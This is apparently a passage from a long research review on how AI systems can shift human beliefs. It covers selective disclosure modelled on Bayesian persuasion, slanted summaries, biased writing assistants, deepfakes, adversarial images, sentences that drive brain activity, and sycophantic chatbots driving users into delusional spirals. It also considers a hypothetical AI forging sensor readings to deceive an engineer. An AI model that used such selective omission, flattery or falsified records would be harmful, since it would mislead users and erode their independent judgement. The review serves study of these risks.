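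The prosecutor can do this because the judge convicts only when her confidence in guilt reaches a threshold. He loses nothing when her confidence falls from 30% to zero, since she would have acquitted at 30% anyway, and those falls let him raise her confidence to the threshold in other cases. If her response rose in exact proportion to her confidence, he would gain nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that when the other person has a limited set of choices, a persuader can nearly always gain if that person wouldn't already do what he wants and there is some information he would be glad to share.

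The largest share of defendants the prosecutor can get convicted is the share who are guilty divided by the confidence the judge requires. If she required 90%, the limit would be 30% ÷ 0.9, or about 33%, barely more than the 30% who would be convicted with a perfect test. The bridge voter starts at 20% confidence and votes for a new bridge at 50%, so someone who designed the inspections could win her vote at most 40% of the time.

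The model assumes that the prosecutor can't suppress or distort the results he obtains. That is a strong assumption, though some institutions come close to meeting it, such as medical journals that require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. Dropping the assumption wouldn't help the prosecutor, because Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating with a rational listener gives the persuader more. Sixty per cent is therefore the highest conviction rate he can achieve, at least with listeners like this judge.

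### Silence as bad news

Many persuaders already have the evidence and only have to decide what to show. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed senders who can't lie but can withhold information. They found that a listener who knows what the sender could have shown can get the sender to reveal everything by assuming the worst about whatever is withheld.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the argument with a laboratory game. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either reports it truthfully or says nothing. A receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a high one.

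Suppose every sender stayed silent. The receiver's best guess would be the average, 3, so senders with a 4 or a 5 would do better by reporting. Once they report, silence means 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, and the sender with a 3 wants to report too. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so the sender with a 2 also reports. Only a sender with a 1 then has any reason to stay silent, and the receiver should treat silence as a 1.

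As senders, the 324 participants reported a 4 or a 5 more than 90% of the time but a 2 only 44.5% of the time. Withholding low numbers worked because receivers were too trusting. In a version with numbers up to 10, receivers guessed 3.4 on average when the sender stayed silent, while the withheld numbers averaged 2.6. Although participants played both roles and hid low numbers themselves, they didn't sufficiently suspect others of doing the same.

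Receivers did improve when they learned the true number after every round, and senders then disclosed more. Someone who asks an AI system about a policy rarely gets such feedback. To learn what the answer left out, she would have to do the research she was using the AI to avoid.

### When the listener doesn't know what the AI has seen

Even a perfectly suspicious listener loses most of this protection if the sender might honestly have nothing to show. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2016) opens with Alberto Gonzales, the American attorney general, who told senators 64 times at a 2007 hearing that he couldn't recall something. The senators knew neither the facts nor whether he knew them. In the paper's model, which builds on work by Dye from 1985, full disclosure is never a stable outcome under such uncertainty, because a seller whose test shows that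 a product is bad can keep quiet and pass for one whose test was inconclusive.

The bridge example shows how quickly the protection weakens as the voter becomes less sure that the chatbot has a report. Suppose a campaign for a new bridge runs a chatbot that will show her an inspection report if it mentions cracks and will otherwise keep quiet. If she knows that the chatbot has a report, she can infer from its silence that the report is clean, and her confidence that the bridge is unsafe should fall from 20% to 11%. If she thinks there is only an even chance that it has one, the probability of silence is 70% if the bridge is unsafe (a 50% chance that there is no report, plus half of the 40% chance that a report is clean) and 90% if it is safe. The strength of the silence as evidence is 70 ÷ 90, or about 0.78, so her confidence should fall only to 16%. If she thinks the chance of a report is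 one in ten, her confidence should stay above 19%, and hiding a clean report does the campaign almost no harm.

A voter can infer very little from the absence of one report from a chatbot's three-paragraph answer. The chatbot may have read nearly everything on the subject, which seems to make the omission more suspicious, but the voter doesn't know whether it found that report. Any answer of readable length also leaves out nearly all of what the system has seen, mostly for good reasons. If the chatbot listed every source it had opened, including those it didn't use, and somebody read the list, that would restore some of Grossman and Milgrom's protection.

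Hummel and colleagues find that if the listener knows whether an adviser is informed, the adviser's loyalty doesn't affect how much the adviser discloses. If she doesn't know, a more loyal adviser can leave her better off, but not always. It may therefore matter a good deal whether the voter's chatbot works for her or for the campaign, even if it would never tell her anything false in either case.

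### Framing, timing and readers who can't work everything out

The prosecutor's ceiling assumes that the judge starts with an accurate idea of how many defendants are guilty. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) adds framing to the model, meaning a message, such as a phrase describing the sender or the evidence, that can change someone's belief in a way Bayes' rule might not allow. The sender chooses the framing before learning the facts, so the choice carries no information about them.

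The prosecutor can make all his later genuine evidence more useful by first framing the case. Suppose his description of the neighbourhood raises the judge's starting confidence to 40%, although the true figure is still 30%. He can now use a test that implicates every guilty defendant and two-thirds of innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, she expects it to implicate 40 guilty people and 40 innocent ones (two-thirds of 60), so an incriminating result still raises her confidence to 50%, which is enough for her to convict. In fact it implicates 30 guilty people and about 47 innocent ones (two-thirds of 70). She convicts 77% of defendants instead of 60%, and only 39% of those she convicts are guilty.

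A sender can also benefit from choosing when to release information. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* describes versions of the theory for repeated contact, in which the sender's best plan can be to withhold information until the receiver's belief reaches a certain level and then release it at random, so that the receiver keeps doing what the sender wants. A chatbot that someone consults every day offers opportunities for this that a single search page doesn't.

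Real readers also have limited time and computing power. The proof in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard* that persuasive selections are hard to find depends on the fact that each new piece of information can change what the others mean. News that the town has lowered the bridge's weight limit might look like ordinary caution by itself, but like a sign of damage next to a report of cracks. With 30 facts, there are more than a billion possible selections. When each fact counts independently, as with the four inspection reports, selection is easy because the persuader keeps only the facts that support the desired conclusion. So computing power should help a persuader most on subjects where facts change each other's meaning, which are also the subjects where a reader will find it hardest to assemble the opposing case herself.

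*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) studies decision-makers that are AI models. Nobody can carry out the exact Bayesian calculation for ordinary text, so the paper examines how much information a given kind of model can use. The idea also applies to people. A campaign that publishes the clean inspection reports on page 300 of an appendix has disclosed them. Grossman and Milgrom's listener would find them there, but a voter with ten minutes to spare would not.

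### Rankings and summaries

In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, which they presented as evidence of a "search engine manipulation effect". Participants researched candidates with a mock search engine whose rankings favoured one candidate. All groups could open the same pages, and only the order differed. Biased rankings shifted undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, and the researchers could disguise the bias so that people showed no awareness of it. The experiments used deliberately slanted rankings in a single session, so they show what a search company could do to undecided voters but aren't evidence that any company had done it.

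Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above or among the links. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock results pages about four publicly debated topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one that stressed either benefits or harms to health. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to its position than people who saw none. The effect on attitudes was larger when the summary was at the top of the page. Familiarity with the issue and trust in AI also made a difference.

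A summary gives more control over what people see than a ranking does. In 2015 a participant could still scroll down to a page that the ranking had placed low. A reader who stops at the summary doesn't see the sources it left out, and she has no list of results from which to guess that there were others.

A summary can be slanted without anyone intending it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested whether four language models kept the original framing when they summarised media interviews and Amazon reviews. Most of the models changed the framing in 14.5% to 16% of summaries, for example from neutral to positive. Phi-3-mini, a small model, changed it in 34.5%. These models are old by late-2026 standards, so the rates may well be lower now. The changes would also partly cancel out if they went in both directions, so a consistent lean of a few per cent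 in one widely used system could do more damage than much larger random errors.

### Writing assistants

A writing assistant offers to finish the user's sentence rather than answer a question or recommend a source. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant was biased for or against social media were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

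Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, examined the keystroke logs from that experiment to see how this happened. They kept 1,291 writing sessions, 462 of them without an assistant, and sorted both the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics. The assistant, built on GPT-3, offered text whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. Addiction and distraction, which was one of the topics, accounted for 18.6% of the critical version's suggestions and 14.5% of the essays written with it.

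Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the writer would cover it by 3.97. A topic that one in five people would have covered anyway would then appear in about half of the essays. When Bhat and colleagues counted only words that people had typed themselves, the odds still rose by a factor of 1.65.

Some of the influence may run from the writer to the assistant. An assistant that completes sentences will suggest something about addiction to a person who has just started writing about addiction, and Bhat and colleagues don't present these figures as strictly causal. The difference between the groups is better evidence, because people were randomly assigned to the positive or the critical assistant. The two groups wrote about different things, and both covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone.

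Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them. One had planned to write mostly about the good side of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Another would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech unprompted. Even people who rejected a suggestion sometimes wrote a reply to it, and so stayed on the assistant's topic. Most felt in full control because they could refuse or edit anything, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant suggested, and they stopped looking for their own while they judged its sentences. About 31% of the average essay came from the assistant, but using it reduced writing time by only about 7.5%.

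In the largest of these studies, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, warnings about the assistant's bias made no difference. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper, describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, then gave their own view on a scale from 1 to 5. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who used a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, including those who accepted none of its suggestions. Roughly three-quarters of those who had the assistant's help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and Scientific American adds that people tended not to notice their views had changed.

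Half a point on a five-point scale equals about 12 points out of 100, which is close to the effect of talking with a chatbot that openly argues a case. The comparison is loose because the topics and participants differed and people gave their views soon after writing an essay. Still, it suggests that a tool people use for help with wording can have as much immediate effect on their views as one built to persuade them.

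### Selection and argument in the same sentence

The experiments with writing assistants, however, did not test true information alone. In the 2026 study, one suggestion was the contested argument that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment to the American constitution, which bans cruel and unusual punishment. The assistant also changed attitudes more than similar points presented as fixed text, so the choice of content can't explain the whole effect. Putting an argument into someone's half-written sentence seems to make it more persuasive, perhaps because people are more easily convinced by reasons they have helped to work out.

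Arguing also involves selection. A chatbot that argues for a new bridge has to choose which points to make, and it makes more of these choices when it can fit more points into a conversation. Almost no real system only selects or only argues, though Epstein and Robertson's rankings probably come close to pure selection. Selective presentation would be hard to defend as a category if each category had to correspond to a separate event in a person's mind.

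Selective presentation is easier to defend as a separate problem when the goal is to detect influence. The search tool showed the bridge voter only the two reports of cracks, and a fact-checker who checked each statement separately would have found no errors. The fault was in the selection, so a checker could find it only by comparing what she saw with the rest of the file.

The prosecutor is even harder to catch because he reports every result he has. He just never ordered the tests that would have cleared more innocent people. An AI research assistant that decides which searches to run is in a similar position, and a complete log of what it read would show no omission. Knowing how the assistant chose its searches wouldn't fully protect the user either, since the judge knew how the prosecutor chose his tests. The user would also need to be able to order different searches.

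This kind of influence also need not look like persuasion. A person who knows that a chatbot is trying to change her mind can argue back, but a list of links or a suggested ending to her sentence gives her nothing to argue with. Checking for Google DeepMind's eight cues, such as appeals to fear and false urgency, would not detect it either. An evaluator would have to ask a system the same question many times and compare the answers with a file that someone else had compiled. The file for the bridge contains four reports, but people disagree about what belongs in the one for the death penalty, so any finding that a summary of that subject is slanted will depend partly on who compiled the file.

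## Control of perception: fabricated evidence, altered images and signals to the brain

Readers can correct a slanted summary by checking the full file, but not if the file is forged or something interferes with how they see it. Control of perception covers both problems and includes three processes with little in common: an AI system can fabricate what people see and hear, alter a real image so that the visual system processes it differently, or, in theory, use pictures and words to push a brain into a chosen state. Fabricated evidence has probably already stopped trains in Lancaster. The evidence for the other two processes comes from laboratory experiments, which found either small effects or effects on something other than belief.

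### Fake speakers, fake crowds and false records

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested whether people could recognise videos from seven recent generators, including Google's Veo 3.1, as fake. Each silent, five-second clip showed one person speaking. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, recognised 52.6% of these fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other collections.

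Volunteers in Shykula and colleagues' study called 52.6% of the fake videos fake, but only 24% of the real ones. The researchers describe 52.6% as barely above chance, which understates the volunteers' ability to tell the two apart. Real videos looked real to them 76% of the time and fake ones 47.4% of the time, a ratio of 1.6. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at even odds and then judges that a video looks real should be only 62% confident that it is genuine. For one generator, LTX 2.3 working from the first frame of a real video, the volunteers caught just 25.2% of the fakes. That lowers the ratio to about 1.02, so the impression that a video is real is practically worthless as evidence.

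Detection software also did poorly. Given one real and one fake clip, the best of nine detectors would pick out the fake about 70% of the time. But all nine were trained on an old collection of face swaps. When the researchers retrained the best one on videos from a single newer generator, its score rose above 93% for three of the four commercial generators but stayed near 70% for the fourth. Some detectors also did fairly well on the LTX clips that fooled nearly everyone, so software can detect traces that people can't see.

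People are also poor judges of when they have been fooled. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants recognised 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes, and felt equally confident about both. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), 110 people received feedback on their mistakes with an older set of videos. Their accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0%, but their confidence still exceeded it by about 12 percentage points. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviewed nine studies of still pictures of faces and found that untrained people often do little better than chance on high-quality fakes.

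These tests remove most of what people use outside the laboratory to judge whether footage is real. A viewer of a muted five-second clip can't ask who posted it or look for another view of the same event. The scores therefore probably exaggerate the danger where people can easily check what they see, though they may understate it where the deception doesn't depend on any single item looking real.

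A fake crowd is one example. Suppose ten neighbours post that the old bridge looks worse than last year, and each post is 1.2 times as likely if the bridge is unsafe as if it is safe. If the neighbours wrote independently, their posts together should raise the voter's estimate that the bridge is unsafe from 20% to 61%. If one AI system wrote all ten, they should count for at most one post, which would raise her estimate to 23%. Each post can be weak evidence on its own, and examining them one at a time won't reveal that they share an author. A cloned voice works differently, by exploiting the listener's existing trust in the person it imitates.

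The hardest case is a false record on a screen that is someone's only view of events. Suppose an engineer monitors a bridge through sensor readings from an office 50 miles away. An AI system that controls her display can show normal readings while the bridge is failing, or alarming ones when it is sound. Studies of fake faces can't be used to estimate her chances of noticing, because a false number has none of the visual flaws that can expose a fake image. If she asks for a camera feed, it may come through the same system. She is safe only if she has a source of information that the system doesn't control, such as a colleague on the riverbank.

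### Edited photographs and false memories

Recognising that an image has been altered may not be enough protection. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 photographs for two minutes, then had them play Pac-Man for two minutes. Participants next saw a second set of visuals, which differed between four groups of 50. For two groups, the researchers had used Photoshop's AI tools to change 12 of the pictures, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. Two groups saw five-second AI videos instead of stills.

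Everyone then answered questions about the original photographs, with the relevant detail hidden. The table gives the average number of false memories for the 12 pictures that the researchers edited for some groups.

| What people saw the second time | False memories out of 12 | Compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| The original photographs again (control) | 2.3 | |
| AI videos of the originals | 2.8 | 1.25 times |
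| AI-edited photographs | 3.8 | 1.67 times |
| AI videos of the edited photographs | 4.6 | 2.05 times |

People in the last group were also more confident in their false memories, by a factor of 1.19. All the groups saw a label saying that the second set was enhanced, so the experiment can't show whether the label reduced the effect, but it didn't prevent false memories of the originals.

"Twice as many false memories" here means only between two and three extra errors, because people in the control group made more than two without any edits. The test came minutes after the pictures, which mostly showed strangers and public events. Some participants may have had no memory of the original and answered from the copy they had just seen. However, participants could also choose "unsure", and they did so about as often in every group.

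Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite older research on more personal memories. In one study, half of the participants developed a full or partial false memory of a childhood event after three interviews with a doctored photograph and guided imagery. The study required skilled interviewers and hand-made pictures. AI makes such pictures easy to produce, and a chatbot might be able to conduct the interviews. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also cite research in which people confused events in virtual reality with real ones, which suggests that headsets could produce false memories too.

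### Small changes to a real image

An image-labeling model gives each possible label a probability, and slightly changing one pixel slightly changes those probabilities. An attacker can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's values to make a wrong label more likely, change them all by a tiny amount, and repeat. The result is an adversarial image, such as a photograph that people still see as a bear but the model labels a truck. Kokotajlo's "Imperius Curse" applies the same idea to producing obedience instead of a wrong label.

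Several early experiments suggested that people respond slightly to adversarial images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* challenged this finding. When its experiments controlled for which images people saw and which labels they could choose from, agreement between people and models dropped to near chance. Some of the earlier agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour.

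Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) avoided some of these problems in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, with no time limit. They had adjusted one version to push vision models towards "cat" and the other to push them towards "truck". They sometimes asked which version looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. People's answers to the same pair depended on the question, so they weren't just picking the clearer picture.

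When the changes to an image were at most 2 levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, people's choices matched the models' predictions 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The choices of a neural network that had not been used to make the images matched 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with larger changes, but even at 16 levels they rarely misnamed a picture shown on its own.

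The effect is real, but no participant came to believe that an omelette was a cat. The experiment could detect such a weak effect because participants had nothing else in the picture to base their answers on. A voter looking at a candidate's photograph usually has much better reasons for her choice, and these would probably outweigh the effect. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that a weak effect could still matter across a whole population, but they also say that nobody knows whether the method could make a politician look more trustworthy. European law already bans some subliminal techniques in AI systems, but the evidence here concerns quick judgements about objects and animals.

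Larger changes have much larger effects. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered pictures using vision models trained on adversarial images to resist them. Fooling such a model usually requires changing features that people also rely on. Participants saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. About 90% of their answers no longer matched the original picture. When the researchers altered a picture to make people see a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

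The changes in that experiment averaged about 20 levels per pixel value, ten times the smallest that Veerabadran and colleagues used. Changes that large may partly draw a faint dog on top of the frog. If so, a viewer who reports a dog is seeing something that is in the image, and the case resembles fabrication more closely.

Newer work casts doubt on how well these models match human vision. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images that pairs of attack-resistant models labelled differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the images generated to make it disagree with another model, each model predicted people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants predicted them at least 85% of the time.

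The test was deliberately hard on the models because it searched for images on which they disagree. On these images, 17 other models that weren't used to make them agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This is compatible with the 2023 experiments. Models can be used to find some changes that sway people, but they don't reliably predict which changes will. An attacker would have to test the images on real viewers, which is expensive for a laboratory but fairly easy for a platform with millions of users.

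### Sentences that raise and lower brain activity

Researchers have also used a language model to control activity in the brain. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues scanned five people while they read 1,000 six-word sentences. They used the scans and GPT2-XL, an early OpenAI language model, to build a model that predicts how strongly a sentence will activate the language network, a set of brain regions that people use to understand and produce language. They then searched 1.8 million sentences for the 250 with the highest predictions and the 250 with the lowest, and showed these to three new people.

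The first group of sentences produced 85.7% more activity than ordinary sentences did, and the second group produced 97.5% less. When the researchers presented the sentences in blocks to four other people, activity rose by 12.9% for the first group and fell by 56.6% for the second. The effects were in the same direction, but their size depended heavily on the set-up.

The sentence "Turin loves me not, nor will" raised activity in the language network, and "We were sitting on the couch" lowered it. Surprising and slightly malformed sentences require more processing, which makes the result less mysterious.

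This is very far from installing a belief, because the experiment controlled only how active the language network was. It did not control what the reader concluded or measure belief. "The bridge is safe" and "the bridge is weak" might well produce similar activity because both are plain sentences, even though they say opposite things. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review that discusses the experiment, points out that the brain's language and reasoning systems are separate, so not all thinking happens in the language network.

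A related experiment came closer to targeting specific content. Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, used 20 hours of brain scans from each of three people to work out what particular spots in their brains respond to, such as descriptions of preparing food. A language model then wrote stories with a paragraph meant to activate each spot, and activity rose in 41 of the 51 spots. But a paragraph about cooking has this effect in the ordinary way, by making the reader think about cooking, and doesn't make her believe anything about it that she would otherwise reject.

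*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adjusts images using EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. To change people's emotions, however, the system relied on participants' own ratings of how they felt, which a chatbot can get by asking.

### Could an AI bypass reasoning altogether?

The argument that control of perception could produce any belief starts from physics. A person's beliefs depend on the state of her brain, and everything she sees or hears changes that state. Inputs other than reasons, good or bad, might therefore produce a given belief. The top level of the superpersuasion scale rests on a similar idea. But the argument has a gap, because a brain state may be possible even if no sight or sound would lead to it from the person's current state.

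The best evidence that carefully designed inputs can produce unusual brain states comes from macaques. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from electrodes implanted at about ten sites in the part of the brain that recognises objects. They fitted a vision model to each animal's responses overnight, and the next day they showed the animal new photographs with changes that a person could hardly see. These photographs strongly changed activity at the chosen sites, sometimes pushing it beyond its normal range, while activity at the other recorded sites changed much less.

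The effect came entirely through the animals' eyes, and the electrodes only measured it. Gaziv and colleagues speculate that augmented-reality glasses could one day deliver such alterations to people, and that the effects might reach connected regions such as the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. They did not test whether the monkeys' perception or behavior changed.

The experiment also shows why going further would be hard. No single alteration worked on every photograph, so the model had to generate a new one for each. The model also had to be fitted to each animal separately, and it still overestimated the effects of the alterations. Tuckute and colleagues' sentences did work on new people without any fitting, but they changed only a coarse measure, the average activity across a whole brain network. The more precise an effect has to be, the more an attacker probably has to know about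 the individual brain.

That knowledge is scarce because acquiring it takes a lot of data from each subject. Each monkey had implants and viewed more than 10,000 images, and participants in Antonello and colleagues' study spent 20 hours listening to stories in a scanner. Technology companies know almost nothing about people's neurons, though they know a great deal about what people click on.

General models of the brain could ease the shortage. TRIBE v2, described in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026), predicts brain responses to video, sound and language, and has reproduced several known findings about language. An attacker could test inputs on it, which weakens Kokotajlo's point that nobody can copy a person and try inputs on the copy. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports an artificial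 image that activated the model's face area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did.

That happened only in the model, and a method that succeeds in a model may work less well elsewhere. When Gaziv and colleagues tried their method on a simulated monkey, they achieved only a fifth of the precision they had predicted, even with a dataset about the size of ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled pictures.

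Effects must be specific as well as strong. In the monkeys, the intended change was about 2.6 times as large as the typical side effect in any one other direction. Ten sites can vary in nine other directions, and together those side effects were slightly larger than the intended change (√9 ÷ 2.6, or about 1.2 times as large). The whole region has around 10 million neurons, which probably vary in at least 1,000 independent ways. If the ratio stayed the same at that scale, the combined side effects would be about 12 times as large as the intended change (√999 ÷ 2.6). Nobody knows whether it would, and many of the side effects might be harmless. But someone who wants the voter to believe that the bridge is unsafe needs to change that belief without disrupting the rest of her mind. Antonello and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when a story aimed at one of three place-related regions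 activated all three.

A much more capable AI would be better at the calculations, but it would still need measurements, because it can't deduce how a particular person's brain is wired from general principles. It is physically plausible that some input could bypass reasoning, but there is no good evidence that any AI could find one for a given person and belief. An experiment in which imperceptible changes to a screen altered what people believed a week later would be a reason to reconsider.

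An AI trying to change the engineer's mind would also have little reason to bypass her reasoning. A false sensor reading requires no brain data and works on almost anyone who can read the display. It is also precise, because the engineer reasons from the number to exactly the belief the forger intended. An attack that bypassed her reasoning would have to produce that belief directly.

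## Trust and dependence: belief change without a persuader

People come to trust AI systems, and this can change their beliefs even when nobody is trying to persuade them, just as a false sensor reading fools the engineer because she trusts her display. A reader of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* pointed to a British case in which police banned Israeli fans from a football match. The decision cited an earlier visit to Britain by the fans' team, but an AI system had invented the visit. Nobody seems to have wanted the police to believe in it; they took an answer from a tool and didn't check it.

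### Handing a belief over

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, define belief offloading as using something outside oneself to form, maintain or revise a belief. It is a form of cognitive offloading, which also includes saving passwords on a computer instead of remembering them. Unlike a password, a belief guides what a person does and what else she concludes.

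Guingrich and colleagues set three conditions, which the bridge voter can illustrate. She asks an assistant whether the old bridge is unsafe, and she believes it is because the assistant says so (uptake). She then reasons from the belief or acts on it, for example by signing a petition (formation). A year later, the belief still guides her when she plans her children's route to school (integration). The definition requires all three, but the researchers also say that the first two may be enough, with integration marking the point where the belief becomes stable. The belief may then affect her other beliefs. For instance, if the town's engineers had declared the bridge safe, she may stop trusting them on other matters.

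These conditions don't separate offloading from ordinary persuasion, because a voter persuaded by a chatbot's good arguments could meet all of them. Guingrich and colleagues' contrast between offloading and delegation is more useful. Someone who asks an AI to collect the arguments and then decides for herself has delegated the research. Someone who believes a claim mainly because the AI endorses it, or keeps believing it only while the AI endorses it, has offloaded the belief. In principle, a researcher could tell them apart by having the AI reverse its verdict without giving a reason, which should change the second person's mind much more than the first's.

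Offloading can be intentional, as when someone asks for a verdict, or unintentional, as when a default or a ranking influences what they believe. It is assisted if the person discusses reasons with the system and automated if they accept a finished answer. It can also be indirect, as when a person accepts an AI's view of which newspapers are reliable and then takes many other beliefs from those newspapers.

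Guingrich and colleagues offer no data, and their examples are debatable. In one, a newcomer to Cambridge follows an AI's advice to shop at an expensive supermarket, keeps going there and comes to see himself as part of a "posh" crowd. That looks as much like a habit as a belief. People also rely on doctors and encyclopaedias without harm. A stronger reason for concern is that millions of people rely on a few AI systems, so one update could shift their beliefs in the same direction.

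### How agreement can strengthen a false belief

Some chatbots tend to agree with their users, which pushes people towards whatever they already suspect. Training on customer feedback encourages this tendency, called sycophancy. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a support group called the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people confident of outlandish beliefs. One accountant began by using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe.

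Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who wonders whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are safe, and she starts out 50% confident that they are. In each round she voices an opinion, and the more confident she is of a view, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot then looks at two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. The user updates by Bayes' rule but assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

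Each report therefore multiplies her odds by 1.5 (60 ÷ 40) in one direction or the other. If she voices a doubt first, a sycophantic chatbot supports it, and her confidence that vaccines are dangerous rises to 60%. She is now more likely to voice the doubt again, and two more reports against vaccines would raise her confidence to 69% and then 77%. Once she has heard 12 more reports against vaccines than for them, she is over 99% confident, the threshold Chandra and colleagues use for a catastrophic spiral.

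The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. An impartial chatbot almost never caused a spiral, because most of its reports pointed to the truth. An always-sycophantic chatbot caused spirals in half of the conversations. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate significantly. A chatbot that made things up at random caused fewer spirals than one that made up whatever the user wanted to hear, so false information alone can't explain the result.

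Preventing the chatbot from lying helps but doesn't solve the problem. With these numbers, a sycophant that reports only true evidence can still support a false opinion 64% of the time, because it fails only when both pieces of evidence point to the truth (60% × 60% = 36%). If such a chatbot always flatters, a user who is more than about 71% confident of the falsehood will voice it so often that the next true report is more likely to strengthen that belief than to weaken it.

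A sycophantic chatbot resembles a prosecutor who wins convictions by choosing which tests to order, except that the prosecutor wants a particular verdict. The chatbot would have supported the truth just as readily if the user had said it first.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and uses its replies to estimate how sycophantic it is. She spirals far less often, though still slightly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Very heavy flattery endangers her less than moderate flattery because she notices it. A sycophantic chatbot that presents only true evidence is harder for her to detect than one that lies.

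A user who starts at 50% and correctly allows for every possible level of sycophancy will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over those levels. The large effects in the simulation therefore depend on a user who wrongly assumes that her chatbot is impartial, so calling her "ideal" is generous. The simulated user also hears from nobody else, whereas a real user can ask a doctor. But real users don't always act on their suspicions. Chat transcripts show that the accountant and another man both came to suspect flattery but kept spiralling.

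Records of real conversations fit the model fairly well. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages gave the user's ideas or actions grand significance. The chatbots often rephrased what the user had said, extended it and added that it was important. Since the study deals with people who had spiralled, it can't show how often such flattery leads to delusions.

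It is also hard to tell whether heavy chatbot use causes delusions. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, point out that it may be an early sign of a delusion that was already developing. They think AI usually contributes to these cases but is rarely the only cause. The best evidence that sycophancy itself changes beliefs comes from an experiment by Rathje and colleagues, which they cite. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people more extreme and more certain in their political attitudes, and people tended to see the chatbot as unbiased.

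### What 1.5 million conversations show

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have tried to measure how common harmful reliance is. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Researchers can rarely tell someone's values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who regretted sending a message the AI had written.

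| What the AI may distort | Example of a severe case | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms that the user is the target of a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions in different parts of life to the AI | 0.018% |

The data came from 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai during one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Another step grouped similar cases and summarised them for the researchers.

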